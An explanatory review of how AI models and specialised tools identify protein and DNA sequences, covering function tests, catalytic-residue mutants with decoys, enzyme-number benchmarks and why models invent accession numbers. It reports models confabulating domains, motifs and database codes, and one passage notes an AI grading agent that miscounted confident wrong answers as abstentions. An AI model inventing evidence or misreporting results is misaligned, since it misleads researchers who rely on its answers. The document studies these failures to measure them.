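Besides effort, the two runs differed in that the second used the stricter settings and a later version of Anthropic's program. The effort level of the first run comes from the researchers' own notes, because the stored results do not record it. More reasoning does not always do harm, since Fable 5.2 was more accurate at high effort in the next-residue replication. This may be because Fable 5.2 knew about the families and could use that knowledge in its reasoning.

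### Naming 12 recently solved proteins

The function test used the 12 proteins whose newly released structures had no close relative among earlier ones. Some of these proteins may still have been in the models' training data, since at least eight of the sequences were already public.

Each model had to predict the protein's structure and function from its sequence. Mungall and Joachimiak then had two separate instances of a Claude model grade the three frontier models' function answers. The graders were not told which model had written each answer, and they compared the answers with the title and molecule name that scientists had deposited with the structure.

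| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Abstained | Graders disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Opus 5.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Across the 36 answers, the models abstained nine times and were plainly wrong eight times, so they abstained for only about half of the proteins they failed to identify. All three models abstained on AcrIIA17, a protein that blocks the CRISPR defence system of bacteria. On HARP1, an insect protein, Fable 5.2 abstained while the other two gave wrong answers.

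With only 12 proteins, the accuracy estimates are very uncertain. Fable 5.2 got five right, and the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 15% to 72%. Most of the correct answers were for members of large, well-studied families, where a model has many related proteins to learn from.

The grading is also somewhat uncertain. The two graders agreed on 32 of the 36 answers, but they were two instances of one model and are likely to make the same mistakes, and no human graded the answers. Two of the three models tested were also Claude models. All four disagreements were about whether a vague answer was an abstention or an error, the distinction that matters most here. In an earlier round of grading, the AI agent that ran the Claude tests had confused the two, counting confident descriptions of the wrong kind of protein as abstentions. Mungall and Joachimiak discarded those grades.

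### Near misses and confabulations

Some wrong answers identify the protein's family correctly but then claim too much, while others have almost no connection to the protein. The structure predictions help to distinguish the two. Each model had to list 20 contacts, which are pairs of residues at least 24 positions apart in the chain but close together in the folded protein. Random pairs would be right about 2% of the time. A model that gets many contacts right has probably inferred something about the protein's fold, even if it gives the wrong name.

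The clearest near miss is Neon's answer for ASPRV1. Neon placed the protein in the right family but misidentified it as DDI2. It got 17 of 20 contacts right, more than either Claude model, so its choice of family had some support. Neon had no support for the name or for its account of what DDI2 acts on, and confabulated both.

Neon also assigned the enzyme PanG, a ketopantoate reductase, to the family of TyrA dehydrogenases. Both graders marked this wrong, but the two kinds of enzyme move hydrogen with the help of closely related molecules, and Neon had 9 of 20 contacts right, so this too looks like inference that reached a similar family instead of the correct one.

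NosH is an enzyme that attaches a fatty prenyl group to a guanidine. Fable 5.2 called it a TenA-family thiaminase, an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1. The model correctly predicted that the protein is almost entirely helical, although labelling every residue as helix would have scored slightly better. None of its 19 usable contacts was right. TenA proteins are also mostly helical, which may be why the model gave that name, but so are many other families. A mostly helical structure is not enough to identify a specific enzyme, so this answer is best classed as a confabulation. Opus 5.5 and Neon also got no contacts right for NosH, but both abstained.

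Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 similarly mistook the designed protein-cutting enzyme for a natural bacterial surface protein. Both models predicted its helices and strands well, with 79% and 76% accuracy against 43% for the best single guess, but neither predicted any contacts correctly. Their claims that the protein was natural and sat on the cell surface went well beyond what they had worked out, and were also confabulations. The models' agreement does not make the answer more credible, since models from one company may well share training data and habits.

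These models can sometimes identify designed proteins. Fable 5.2 correctly identified desE2D, the other designed protein in the set, and got 11 of 20 contacts right. Opus 5.5 abstained, and Neon was wrong.

Across all 12 proteins, 52% of Fable 5.2's predicted contacts were right when its function answer was correct or partly correct, compared with 14% when it was not. For Neon, the figures were 67% and 16%. Mungall and Joachimiak rightly point out that structure and function do not always go together, and AtDUC1 is the most interesting exception. Fable 5.2 correctly suggested that this plant domain removes ubiquitin, but only 2 of its 19 contacts were right, and the other two models abstained. A model that had learned the function from the earlier preprint would be likely to produce this result, but the result does not prove that it did, because a few residues at the active site can also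 reveal an enzyme's type.

The domains that Opus 4.6 reported in shuffled proteins are the clearest confabulations in the study. A strange answer about a natural protein might reflect a distant relationship that nobody has noticed, but a shuffled protein has no relatives, so no sequence evidence could support assigning it to a family.

### The same pattern in a larger test

If many errors are near misses, models should do much better on broad claims than on specific ones. *AMix-2* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) reports results that allow a check on more proteins. Its ProteinArena benchmark uses proteins that first appeared in Swiss-Prot in 2025 or later and had less than 30% identity to earlier ones. In one task, a model received a sequence and had to give the enzyme's EC number, a four-part code that becomes more specific with each part. In 2.7.7.60, for instance, the 2 means that the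 enzyme transfers a chemical group, the first 7 means that the group contains phosphorus, and the last two parts narrow this down to a single reaction.

| Model or tool | First part correct | First two | First three | Whole number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 61.6% | 51.5% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 34.3% | 31.3% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.4% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
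| GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 18.2% | 14.1% | 9.1% |
| BLAST search | 36.4% | 31.3% | 29.3% | 21.2% |

The percentages are based on 99 enzymes. Opus 4.7 got every part of the enzyme number right for 25 and only the first three parts right for another 26. For those 26, the model identified the type of reaction but not the exact one. There are too many possible combinations of three parts for luck to explain the result.

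The first part alone is much weaker evidence. Only seven top-level classes exist, and some are far more common than others, so a model could do fairly well by naming a common class every time. Opus 4.6 got the first part right for 42 enzymes, but only 21 of those also had the second part right. Some of the 42 were probably lucky guesses. Qiu and colleagues did not include shuffled sequences, which would have shown how many.

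BLAST got the first part of the EC number right for 36 enzymes and still got the full number right for 21, because it copies the entire number from the closest known relative. When that relative catalyzes the same reaction, every part is correct. Opus 4.7 did much better than BLAST on the broad class but only slightly better on the exact reaction, which is consistent with the model having learned the general patterns of enzyme families better than the details of individual enzymes.

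Opus 4.7 got almost three times as many complete numbers right here as Opus 4.6, and it was also the first Claude model with a clear advantage on real sequences in Tu's test. The improvement therefore appears with the same model in two independent tests. However, Qiu and colleagues could not control what the general-purpose models had seen in training, so some correct answers may come from recall.

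### What happens with DNA?

A short piece of DNA gives a model less information than a protein sequence does. Most of the human genome does not code for proteins, and the pattern of a random fragment does not show which chromosome it comes from. To identify the chromosome, a model would have to have memorised the genome or search it.

GeneTuring, a set of 1,600 questions about genes and genomes, tests this directly. Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*. Two of its tasks use DNA fragments of 100 to 150 letters. In one, the model has to identify the human chromosome a fragment comes from, and in the other, it has to identify the species from among seven, ranging from yeast to human. In other tasks, the model has to translate a gene into protein, retrieve the DNA at a given position, or write code to find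 a fragment's chromosome or species.

Models without database access, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored near zero on both fragment tasks or reported that they could not do them. Picking one of the seven species at random would be right about 14% of the time, so a score near zero suggests that the models were mostly declining to answer. Shang and colleagues found that models often admitted they could not do these tasks. Gemini Advanced, for example, replied to one question that nobody could determine the exact organism from such a short sequence. The same models rarely declined when asked to convert an Ensembl code to a gene name, and GPT-4o without web access got 99% of those wrong. They seem to have treated the code conversion as an ordinary question of fact rather than a task that required a search, as they did with raw DNA.

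These models are now two years old. Later work with GeneTuring has mostly measured how much tools help, and the results below don't show what a model does with DNA on its own. SeqSnap, which Shang and colleagues built by connecting GPT-4o to NCBI's BLAST service, found the right chromosome for 92% of fragments and the right species for 85%. An earlier system of this kind scored 0.44 on the human task in *GeneGPT* (2023), but that evaluation gave half a point for the right chromosome with the wrong position, so the two systems may have performed similarly. *Beyond GeneGPT* (2025) gave open models similar tools and reports scores of 0.2 to 0.5 on human fragments and 0.8 to 0.9 on species, from ten questions per task. *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that using several cooperating agents improved alignment by a further 28.8%.

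*GenomeQA* (Long, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that. It tested six models on 5,200 questions about raw DNA, each with two or four options. Gemini 3 Pro did best, scoring 66% on the two-option questions (chance is 50%) and 61% on the four-option ones (chance is 25%). It correctly identified whether a fragment came from a virus, a bacterium or a mammal in 77 to 79% of cases. These groups differ in their overall mix of DNA letters, so a model can do well at this without recognising any gene.

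Splice sites, the points where a cell cuts non-coding stretches out of the RNA copy of a gene, were much harder. Some of the questions used DNA shuffled so that each pair of neighbouring letters occurred as often as before. On the two-option questions, the six models scored between 48% and 54%, no better than chance.

Naming the target in the question also helped a great deal, but someone with an unidentified sequence cannot supply that hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 64% of the time when asked which of four sequences contained a binding site for CTCF, a protein that helps fold chromosomes into loops. When the question mentioned the loops instead of CTCF, its accuracy fell to 27%.

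Long and colleagues sorted 200 of Gemini 3 Pro's errors by type. In 79% of them, the model relied too heavily on a general rule about some element in the sequence or on the overall mix of letters. For instance, it classified a viral fragment as bacterial because the fragment was rich in G and C, a poor inference based on a real feature of the sequence. In another 13%, the model cited stretches of DNA that the input did not contain. It called one sequence a promoter, a switch at the start of a gene, because of the patterns GGGCGG and CCGCCC, neither of which occurs in it. The model made up this evidence, much as a model invented motifs for the fimbrial protein in Zhuang and colleagues' study.

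In the remaining 8% of errors, the model misidentified shuffled DNA as a real sequence. In one case, its stated reason was that the motifs were too complex to be random. These percentages are calculated from errors only and depend on how many shuffled sequences the questions contained, so they do not give a rate of confabulation.

The instructions also told the models not to hedge and always to choose an option. Long and colleagues added this rule because the models in a pilot had often refused to answer for lack of evidence. Some of the errors may therefore be answers that a model would otherwise have withheld. GeneTuring allowed models to decline, and they often did, but the two benchmarks also use different models and questions, so comparing them cannot show how much the instruction matters.

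## How reliable are the functions models assign to unfamiliar sequences?

A model that places a protein in the right family can still be wrong about what the protein does. The clearest examples are pseudoenzymes. *The evolving world of pseudoenzymes* (Eyers and Murphy, 2016) describes these as proteins with an enzyme's fold but little or no catalytic activity, because key residues are missing. Many pseudoenzymes have other functions in the cell. For example, FAM20A has no kinase activity of its own but binds to the kinase FAM20C and makes it more active (Goldberg and Sreelatha, 2023, *Emerging functions of pseudoenzymes*).

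Active kinases normally have three short motifs. The lysine in the VAIK motif positions ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate. The aspartate in HRD acts as the base that drives the transfer, and the aspartate in DFG binds a metal ion that holds ATP in place. Biologists class about 10% of human kinases as pseudokinases, usually because at least one of these motifs is missing.

A model could ignore the motifs and still be right about 90% of the time by calling every human protein with a kinase fold active. This shortcut would also work for enzymes in general. In *Comprehensive annotation of the enzymes of Drosophila melanogaster*, Garapati, Zaru and colleagues (2025) classed 313 fruit fly genes, 8% of those that encode enzyme-like proteins, as pseudoenzymes. Databases had wrongly listed many of them as active. A test of whether models check the catalytic residues therefore needs far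 more inactive proteins than a random sample would contain.

A missing motif does not prove that a protein is inactive. The kinase WNK1 lacks the VAIK lysine but uses another lysine from a neighbouring strand. POMK lacks all three motifs and still attaches phosphate to a sugar. SelO has a kinase fold but attaches AMP, a different part of the ATP molecule, to other proteins. According to the review *There’s more to death than life*, most pseudokinase labels come from sequence analysis rather than experiments, so some are probably wrong.

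### Changing one catalytic residue

To test whether models read the catalytic residues, Mungall and Joachimiak changed them one at a time in 20 active kinases and 20 other enzymes from Swiss-Prot. They gave the models three versions of each kinase, one natural, one with the HRD aspartate changed to asparagine, and one with the ATP-binding lysine changed to methionine. For each of the other enzymes, they gave the natural form and a version with one active-site residue changed to alanine. They asked the models which catalytic residues were present, which were missing or substituted, and whether the protein was active.

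The table gives the number of mutants, out of 20 of each kind, in which a model reported the changed position.

| Model and effort | Kinase aspartate | Kinase lysine | Active site of another enzyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, low | 20 | 16 | 11 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 18 | 1 | 2 |

The three frontier models called all 20 natural kinases active and none of the aspartate mutants active, but they did less well on the lysine mutants. Opus 5.5 called 7 of the 20 lysine mutants active, and Neon called 4 active. Each model had failed to report the mutation in the same number of lysine mutants, so they probably overlooked the change in most of these cases. Neon also called 8 of the 20 mutants of other enzymes active.

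Opus 4.6 called 17 of the lysine mutants and 14 of the other enzyme mutants active at high effort, but only 2 of the aspartate mutants. At low effort, it called 52 of the 60 mutants active and reported no changed positions. Extra reasoning helped it find the missing aspartate, although it had led the same model to invent domains in shuffled proteins. One likely explanation is that HRD is a textbook motif that a model can look for letter by letter. The sequence around the lysine varies more between kinases, and the active sites of other enzymes differ between families, so finding them takes more knowledge of the family.

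A model that called every altered protein inactive would also do well on these mutants. Mungall and Joachimiak therefore made decoys with the same type of substitution at a position with no known function. They chose the positions at random after excluding the neighbourhood of every annotated site, and half of the decoy changes were at least 46 residues from the nearest catalytic position. Two enzymes had no suitable position, which left 58 decoys in 38 proteins. The next table shows how many sequences each Claude model called active.

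| Model and effort | Natural protein (of 38) | Catalytic mutant (of 58) | Decoy (of 58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | 38 | 3 | 58 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 37 | 8 | 58 |
| Opus 4.6, low | 34 | 45 | 50 |

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 clearly responded to where a sequence was changed, not just to whether it was changed. Their verdicts were also stable across two runs of the natural proteins and mutants, with Fable 5.2 giving the same verdict on 99 of 100 sequences and Opus 5.5 on 96. Opus 4.6 treated catalytic mutants and decoys much alike, but it was tested on the decoys only at low effort. Neon was not tested on the decoys. Its answers on the natural kinases show that it does not call everything inactive, but it could still tend to reject altered sequences.

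The decoys left conserved positions unchanged, which are those that stay the same across a family. So a model could pass by noticing that a normally constant residue had changed, without knowing what the residue does. Mungall and Joachimiak also assumed, without measuring, that the catalytic mutants are inactive and the decoys harmless.

The larger limitation is that the models may already know the natural versions of these proteins well, since all 40 come from Swiss-Prot. Each mutant changes only one letter of a possibly familiar sequence, whereas natural pseudoenzymes usually differ from their active relatives at many positions. One accidental result suggests the ability extends a little further. A laboratory had released a structure of ASPRV1, the protein-cutting enzyme from the function test, with its catalytic motif changed from DSG to NSG. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both reported the missing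 aspartate and said the protein was probably inactive, although the prompt had not asked about activity. Neon missed the change.

### How models reach a confident "active"

Models sometimes called a mutant enzyme active after assigning the catalytic role to the wrong residue. In one case, Mungall and Joachimiak replaced a catalytic glutamate, residue 318, in a fruit fly enzyme that transfers a sugar. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 then named the glutamate next to it, residue 317, as the catalytic base and called the enzyme active, even though Fable 5.2 had correctly named residue 318 in the natural protein. Fable 5.2 seems to have predicted a catalytic glutamate in that part of the sequence and picked the nearest one. Neon also called the mutant active, but it had never identified a catalytic glutamate in the protein, so the change made no difference to its answer.

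In another case, the protein was ROP17, a kinase from the parasite *Toxoplasma*, with its ATP-binding lysine changed to methionine. Fable 5.2 reported the substitution but proposed that it did not matter because a nearby lysine would take over. This is biologically reasonable, since displaced lysines do this job in WNK1 and POMK. But the rest of WNK1 had time to evolve to suit the new arrangement, whereas ROP17 had lost its lysine to a single artificial change. Researchers also confirmed the role of WNK1's displaced lysine by showing that mutating it abolished activity, but Fable 5.2 had no comparable evidence for ROP17.

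The same model reasoned well about a different ROP17 mutant, which lacked the catalytic aspartate. It reported that the other motifs were intact but the HRD-type motif was now HGN, and concluded that the protein had become a pseudokinase. A user who saw only the two explanations would find both plausible. Explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so the decoy results are better evidence that a model uses the catalytic residues than its explanations are.

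### Why agreement with a database is not accuracy

For the 20 proteins that Swiss-Prot names inactive kinases, the models mostly recalled the name, but such labels can be uncertain. Mungall and Joachimiak checked only three of the 20 labels against the literature, and all three were complicated.

All four models called the plant protein RLK902 inactive, although an assay found it active. The same was true of RKL1, a closely related plant protein. The Swiss-Prot entry for RLK902 lists the assay result beside the prediction that its kinase domain is inactive. A test-tube assay does not settle what the proteins do in the plant, but it is stronger evidence than a protein's name.

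The third protein, kin-32 from the worm *C. elegans*, has the opposite problem. The frontier models labeled it active and cited its intact motifs. Swiss-Prot lists it as inactive because an experiment found no activity when mouse cells produced the protein. The scientists who ran that experiment said kin-32 might work in the worm but not have been switched on in mouse cells. The models read the catalytic residues correctly but may still be wrong about activity, because those residues alone can't distinguish an inactive protein with intact motifs from an ordinary active kinase.

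Sometimes a model's answer has better support than the database entry. YrfG is a bacterial enzyme that removes phosphate from nucleotides. UniProt lists the aspartate at position 9 as its nucleophile, the residue that attacks the substrate, but Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Neon all placed the nucleophile at position 16. Mungall and Joachimiak aligned YrfG with 11 relatives. Seven of these have a nucleophile identified by experiment, and in all seven it lined up with position 16. In two predicted structures, the aspartate at position 16 is within 3.3 ångströms (about a third of a nanometre) of the magnesium ion that the reaction needs, while the one at position 9 is more than 20 ångströms away. The structures were predicted from distant templates, but they agree with the alignment.

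UniProt inferred the position it gives for YrfG from similarity to other proteins rather than from an experiment on YrfG. The same is true of ENV9, a yeast enzyme. UniProt gives its catalytic serine as residue 172, while the models gave residue 173. The evidence again favours the models, but less strongly, because the two serines are adjacent and nobody has tested either.

These errors also affect the test scores. Mungall and Joachimiak mutated the residues that UniProt listed, so they probably left the real catalytic residue of YrfG in place. The models were marked wrong for calling this mutant active, but they may have been right. Of the 18 mutants of enzymes other than YrfG and ENV9, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each called only 1 active, and Neon called 6 active.

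For both YrfG and the fruit fly enzyme, a model named a different residue from the one in the database. The models named position 16 of YrfG in both the natural protein and the mutant, whereas Fable 5.2 switched to a new residue in the fruit fly enzyme only after its first choice was replaced. Anyone who doubts a catalytic residue that a model names can change that residue in the sequence and ask again.

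Models also learn from database annotations, and errors of this kind are common enough to matter. At the start of the fruit fly review, 4,015 genes were annotated as having catalytic activity. Garapati and colleagues removed the annotation from 657 of them and added it to 452 others. Most of the false annotations came from automatic pipelines or belonged to helper proteins that are part of an enzyme complex but don't catalyse anything. The reviewers also withdrew the label "not active" from 21 genes. Even after the review, only 31% of the fly's enzymes have direct experimental evidence for their activity, compared with 61% in humans and 80% in yeast.

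### Automatic names for uncharacterised proteins

In 2022, UniProt began replacing the label "Uncharacterized protein" with names generated by ProtNLM, a language model from Google Research. In UniProt's interview *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), Andreea Gane, one of the model's developers, compares it to machine translation, with the amino-acid sequence as a sentence in one language and the protein name as its translation into another. Unlike a general-purpose model, ProtNLM was trained on about 232 million pairs of sequences and names.

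*Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* (Levy Karin and Steinegger, 2025) summarises the developers' results for ProtNLM, which reproduced the existing UniProt name exactly in 57% of test cases. Curators examined a sample of the rest and estimated that another 35% of all cases were correct, since one protein can have several good names. They could neither support nor reject the remaining 8%. UniProt then adopted ProtNLM's names for 49 million of its 56 million uncharacterised proteins.

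The test results do not carry over to those 49 million uncharacterised proteins. The test used proteins that already had names, whereas UniProt's usual automatic systems had failed to annotate the uncharacterised ones. These have fewer informative relatives, so a model is more likely to guess, and curators have less to check a guess against. In EMBL-EBI's announcement of the project, *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation*, the curator Elena Speretta calls the names "overall remarkably good" but also says that very little is known about many of the proteins.

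ProtNLM's developers were able to check one name the model assigned, Cas9, which is the DNA-cutting enzyme used in gene editing. The model had given this name to about 1,500 uncharacterised proteins. The developers predicted the structures of these proteins and compared them with known ones. Of the 100 with the highest model scores, 68 resembled Cas9 and another 16 resembled related proteins. This success may not be typical, because Cas9 is large and distinctive.

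Durairaj, Waterhouse and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe*, tested the names a model assigns without knowing the right answers. They reasoned that a model should give similar names to members of a family it recognises, and widely varying names when it is guessing. They grouped millions of proteins by sequence similarity and measured how much of each group's sequence had an informative annotation. On average, annotations covered at least 95% of the sequence in "bright" groups and at most 5% in "dark" groups. For each group, they then divided the number of distinct names by the total number of names.

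That share averaged 19% in dark groups and 10% in bright ones. Counting distinct words instead of whole names, to allow for small variations, gave 7% and 4%. The 53 proteins in the worst dark group share a fold, but they were given names as unrelated as "Integrase", "dynein light chain", "prophage protein" and a subunit of a respiratory enzyme. "Prophage protein" may be right, because their genes often lie near those of viruses that infect bacteria, and a prophage is such a virus within a bacterial genome. In another group of 54, the names included "Transposase" and "Acyl-CoA dehydrogenase", but a structure search matched enzymes that cut DNA, and every member had the residues of those enzymes' active site.

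Varied names within a family are good evidence of confabulation, because at most a few of them can be right. Consistent names are much weaker evidence of accuracy, because a model could give every member of a family the same wrong name. Most dark groups had names that varied little. Durairaj and colleagues identified 290 dark groups with especially varied names, covering 37,211 distinct sequences, and began to define a Pfam family for each. The 53 proteins of the worst group now belong to DUF6874, a name that doesn't specify a function.

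UniProt also began to combine the predictions of many separately trained models, some of which took the organism's name as an additional input. The organism matters because a name such as "capsid protein" is likely only in a virus. From release 2023_01, UniProt required a higher model score and ran an automatic search for supporting evidence before it displayed a name. Many of the names that Durairaj and colleagues had studied reverted to "uncharacterized protein". UniProt thus withheld names largely by filtering the models' output, which a person who pastes a sequence into a chatbot cannot do.

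### Wrong enzyme numbers in *E. coli*

Free-text names are hard to grade in large numbers, but EC numbers, the four-part codes for enzyme reactions, are easier to check against what biologists know about an organism. DeepECTransformer is a specialised model that predicts EC numbers from sequence. Its developers used it to assign numbers to 453 *E. coli* proteins of unknown function and confirmed three of the predictions in the laboratory. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (2025), de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues checked all 453 by hand, using databases and published experiments.

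| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already gave the function | 136 |
| Correct, but vaguer than the UniProt annotation | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Wrong, same enzyme number repeated for many proteins | 126 |
| Wrong, contradicted by other evidence | 77 |
| Wrong, function of a related protein in the same family | 42 |

The model was right on 166 proteins (37%) and wrong on 245 (54%). Even the correct answers contain little new information. UniProt listed the same EC number for 121 of them, and about 87% of those numbers were already in the version of UniProt that supplied the training data, so the model could have recalled them.

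The repeated numbers look most like guesses. The model labelled 12 of the proteins histidine kinases, although none of them resembles a histidine kinase in sequence. Experiments had already established other functions for eight of them, including one that helps transport iron. Histidine kinases are common in bacteria, and *E. coli* has 29 annotated ones. de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when the model detects nothing informative in a sequence, it defaults to labels that were frequent in training.

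Many of the other errors conflict with basic facts about *E. coli*. The model labeled the protein YjhQ a mycothiol synthase, but *E. coli* does not make mycothiol and lacks the other enzymes in the pathway. It assigned YrhB a function that another protein, QueD, performs. Mutants without QueD lack the activity, so YrhB evidently does not provide it. A human annotator would catch such errors by looking beyond the sequence. A general-purpose model might too, since its training data includes text about bacterial metabolism, but the study did not include one.

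YciO shows how family membership can mislead even when the active site is intact. It belongs to the same Pfam family as TsaC, an enzyme that helps modify transfer RNA, and shares most of TsaC's active-site residues. DeepECTransformer gave YciO the same EC number as TsaC, and its developers detected the predicted activity in a test tube. But YciO was about 20,000 times slower than TsaC under similar conditions (0.14 nanomolar per minute versus 2.8 micromolar per minute), and it cannot replace TsaC in living cells. De Crécy-Lagard and her colleagues think that YciO retains a trace of an ancestor's activity and now does something else, possibly with ribosomal RNA. The catalytic-residue test could not catch this kind of error because YciO has most of the residues.

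The 54% error rate applies to unusually difficult proteins. *E. coli* is among the best-studied organisms, so its proteins that still have no known function are those that decades of research have failed to explain. A model would do better on a random sample of *E. coli* proteins, but people are most likely to want predictions for the difficult ones.

The researchers also estimated how much each residue influenced the model's predictions. A few residues stood out in correct predictions, often at catalytic or conserved positions, but the profile for wrong predictions was nearly flat, as if the model had made little use of the sequence. These profiles are averages over groups of proteins, so they do not show that the method could flag an individual wrong answer.

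### Does fine-tuning beat a database search?

Developers have also fine-tuned language models to describe proteins in words by training them further on sequences paired with descriptions. Published scores for these models can look high. In *Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared them with a method that involves no understanding. It gives each test protein the description of the most similar protein in the training set.

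Copying the answer from the most similar training protein scored higher than the best fine-tuned model on two benchmarks. On the protein tasks of Mol-Instructions, a widely used benchmark, copying with the search program MMseqs2 averaged 66.7 and the best fine-tuned model averaged 63.4. On UniProtQA, copying scored 88.2 and the best fine-tuned model 62.0. The cause was overlap between the training and test sets. In most tasks, more than half of the test proteins had the same answer as their nearest neighbour in the training set, and in some cases more than 95% did. A model can do well on such a test by memorising training examples, without having to deal with an unfamiliar protein.

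The scoring added to the problem, because these benchmarks often use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the right answer is "ABC transporter domains". A reply that named these domains but introduced them in different words scored 0.27, while a reply that named three other domains but copied the reference's opening phrase scored 0.83. The wrong reply shared 13 of the reference's 15 words, missing only the two that identified the domains.

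Wu and colleagues therefore built a harder version of Mol-Instructions. They kept similar proteins from appearing in both the training and test sets, and removed test questions whose answers appeared in the training set. They also introduced a score that compares only the biological terms. The table shows the results for questions about catalytic activity, with all scores out of 100.

| Method | Original test, ROUGE-L | Harder test, ROUGE-L | Harder test, biological terms only |
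|---|---|---|---|
| BioT5+, fine-tuned | 71.8 | 39.6 | 0.2 |
| BioGPT, fine-tuned | 54.2 | 43.9 | 0.6 |
| Copying the nearest protein (MMseqs2) | 75.6 | 48.9 | 12.6 |
| Copying the nearest protein (ESM-2) | 75.2 | 49.7 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 with example questions | – | 40.8 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 with retrieved annotations | – | 46.4 | 38.9 |

BioT5+ fell from 71.8 to almost zero on the harder test, but its score on ROUGE-L, the usual metric, stayed near 40. Its confabulations still earned substantial credit because they were fluent scientific sentences of the right form, even though the biology in them was nearly always wrong.

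The harder test may exaggerate the failure somewhat. It excludes every answer seen in training, so a fine-tuned model has to combine terms in new ways to be fully right, and copying a training answer can be only partly right. GPT-4.1 is also older than the Claude models that can read sequences, so its score of 0.1 doesn't indicate how Fable 5.2 would score.

Copying the answer from the nearest training protein can also fail, because that protein may come with the answer to a different question. When Wu and colleagues expanded the search from the training examples for the task in question to those for all tasks, the MMseqs2 score fell from 76.0 to 25.4 on general descriptions and from 75.6 to 37.6 on catalytic activity.

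GPT-4.1 improved most when it was given the annotations of several similar proteins, each marked as a high, medium or low match. Its score for biological terms on catalytic activity rose from 0.1 to 38.9, more than twice the score from copying. Almost all the information about the protein came from the search, and the model chose among the annotations and fitted them to the question.

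## Why do models invent accession numbers?

A database search returns a protein's accession number along with its name because both are in the same record. A language model without a database has to produce the accession number from memory, since it cannot work it out from the sequence.

### What the characters mean

Human granzyme A, an enzyme that immune cells use to kill infected cells, has records in all the large databases. UniProt's *User Manual* (2025) uses it as a sample entry and lists its codes side by side.

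| Database | Code for granzyme A | Format of this code |
|---|---|---|
| UniProt | P12544 | Letters and digits in a set pattern |
| GenBank (DNA record) | M18737 | One letter, five digits |
| GenBank (protein record) | AAA52647.1 | Three letters, five digits, version |
| RefSeq (protein record) | NP_006135.1 | NP for protein, digits, version |
| Ensembl (gene record) | ENSG00000145649.8 | ENS for Ensembl, G for gene, eleven digits, version |

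GenBank is the US archive of sequences that researchers submit, RefSeq is NCBI's set of reference sequences, and Ensembl is a European genome database. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) explains that the letters at the start of an accession number help users recognise the database, and that the number after the dot tracks updates to the sequence. Ensembl also adds letters for most species other than humans, so mouse gene codes start with ENSMUSG.

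The other characters only distinguish one record from another. In the forum thread *What is the difference between Uniprot Accession Numbers*, a contributor relays UniProt's confirmation that its codes have no meaning. Nothing in P12544 shows that the protein is an enzyme, that it is found in immune cells or that it is human. The first letter is a rough indication of a code's age, since the earliest codes began with P and later ones with O or Q, before UniProt started using the rest of the alphabet.

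A model can learn the format of UniProt codes without learning which code belongs to which protein. Every UniProt code in the training text is an example of the format, but the model can learn that granzyme A is P12544 only from text that mentions the two together. A model that has not learned this pairing still gives most of its probability to strings in the right format, because such strings nearly always follow the words "UniProt accession" in its training text. That probability is spread over millions of codes, each of them very unlikely. But the model writes a code piece by piece, adding some letter or digit at each step, so it still produces a complete code that looks just like one it had memorised.

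### How often does a guess hit a real record?

A wrong code may belong to another protein or to nothing at all. For UniProt, the chance of each depends mainly on the length of the code. Bioregistry, a catalogue of identifier formats, gives the exact pattern. A code that starts with O, P or Q continues with a digit, three characters that can each be a letter or a digit, and a final digit. A code that starts with any of the other 23 letters continues with a digit and a block of four characters: a letter, two letters or digits, and a digit. It can have a second block of the same kind, which brings it to ten characters. The number of possible six-character codes is

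$$3 \cdot 10 \cdot 36^3 \cdot 10 + 23 \cdot 10 \cdot (26 \cdot 36^2 \cdot 10) = 91{,}497{,}600,$$

and the number of possible ten-character codes is

$$23 \cdot 10 \cdot (26 \cdot 36^2 \cdot 10)^2 \approx 26.1 \text{ trillion}.$$

UniProt introduced 10-character accession numbers because it expected to run out of six-character ones in 2014, according to a notice reposted as *Uniprotkb Accession Number Format To Be Extended To 10 Characters*.

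The database has recently become much smaller. UniProt's *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025) announced that the database would keep curated entries, one or a few representative sets of proteins per species, and other entries with important biological data. UniProt moved the rest to an archive called UniParc. UniProt (2026) still listed about 203 million entries in January 2026. An analysis from the same month, *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, counted 141,148,902 entries that would remain after the last planned removals.

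If all 141 million records had ten-character codes, a random ten-character code would match a live record about once in 185,000 tries. A model would probably do better, because the ten-character codes in use typically begin with A0A, as in A0A023GPI8, one of Bioregistry's examples. About 4.4 billion possible codes begin that way. A model that had learned this pattern and guessed the rest would therefore match a live record at most 3% of the time, and nearly all its wrong ten-character codes would still be fabricated.

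Six-character codes are different because UniProt has already assigned nearly all of them, though its release totals don't show how many are still live. The entries due to remain after the clean-up make up about 43% of those the database held in 2025 and early 2026. If six-character codes survived at the same rate, about four in ten random guesses would match a live record. This is a rough estimate because older codes have also been through earlier clean-ups, while curated entries, many of which have short codes, were exempt from this one.

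A guessed code in the style of P12544 is therefore often misassigned, while a guessed ten-character code is nearly always fabricated. Misassigned codes are harder to notice because the link opens a real record for another protein, with a name, a sequence and references.

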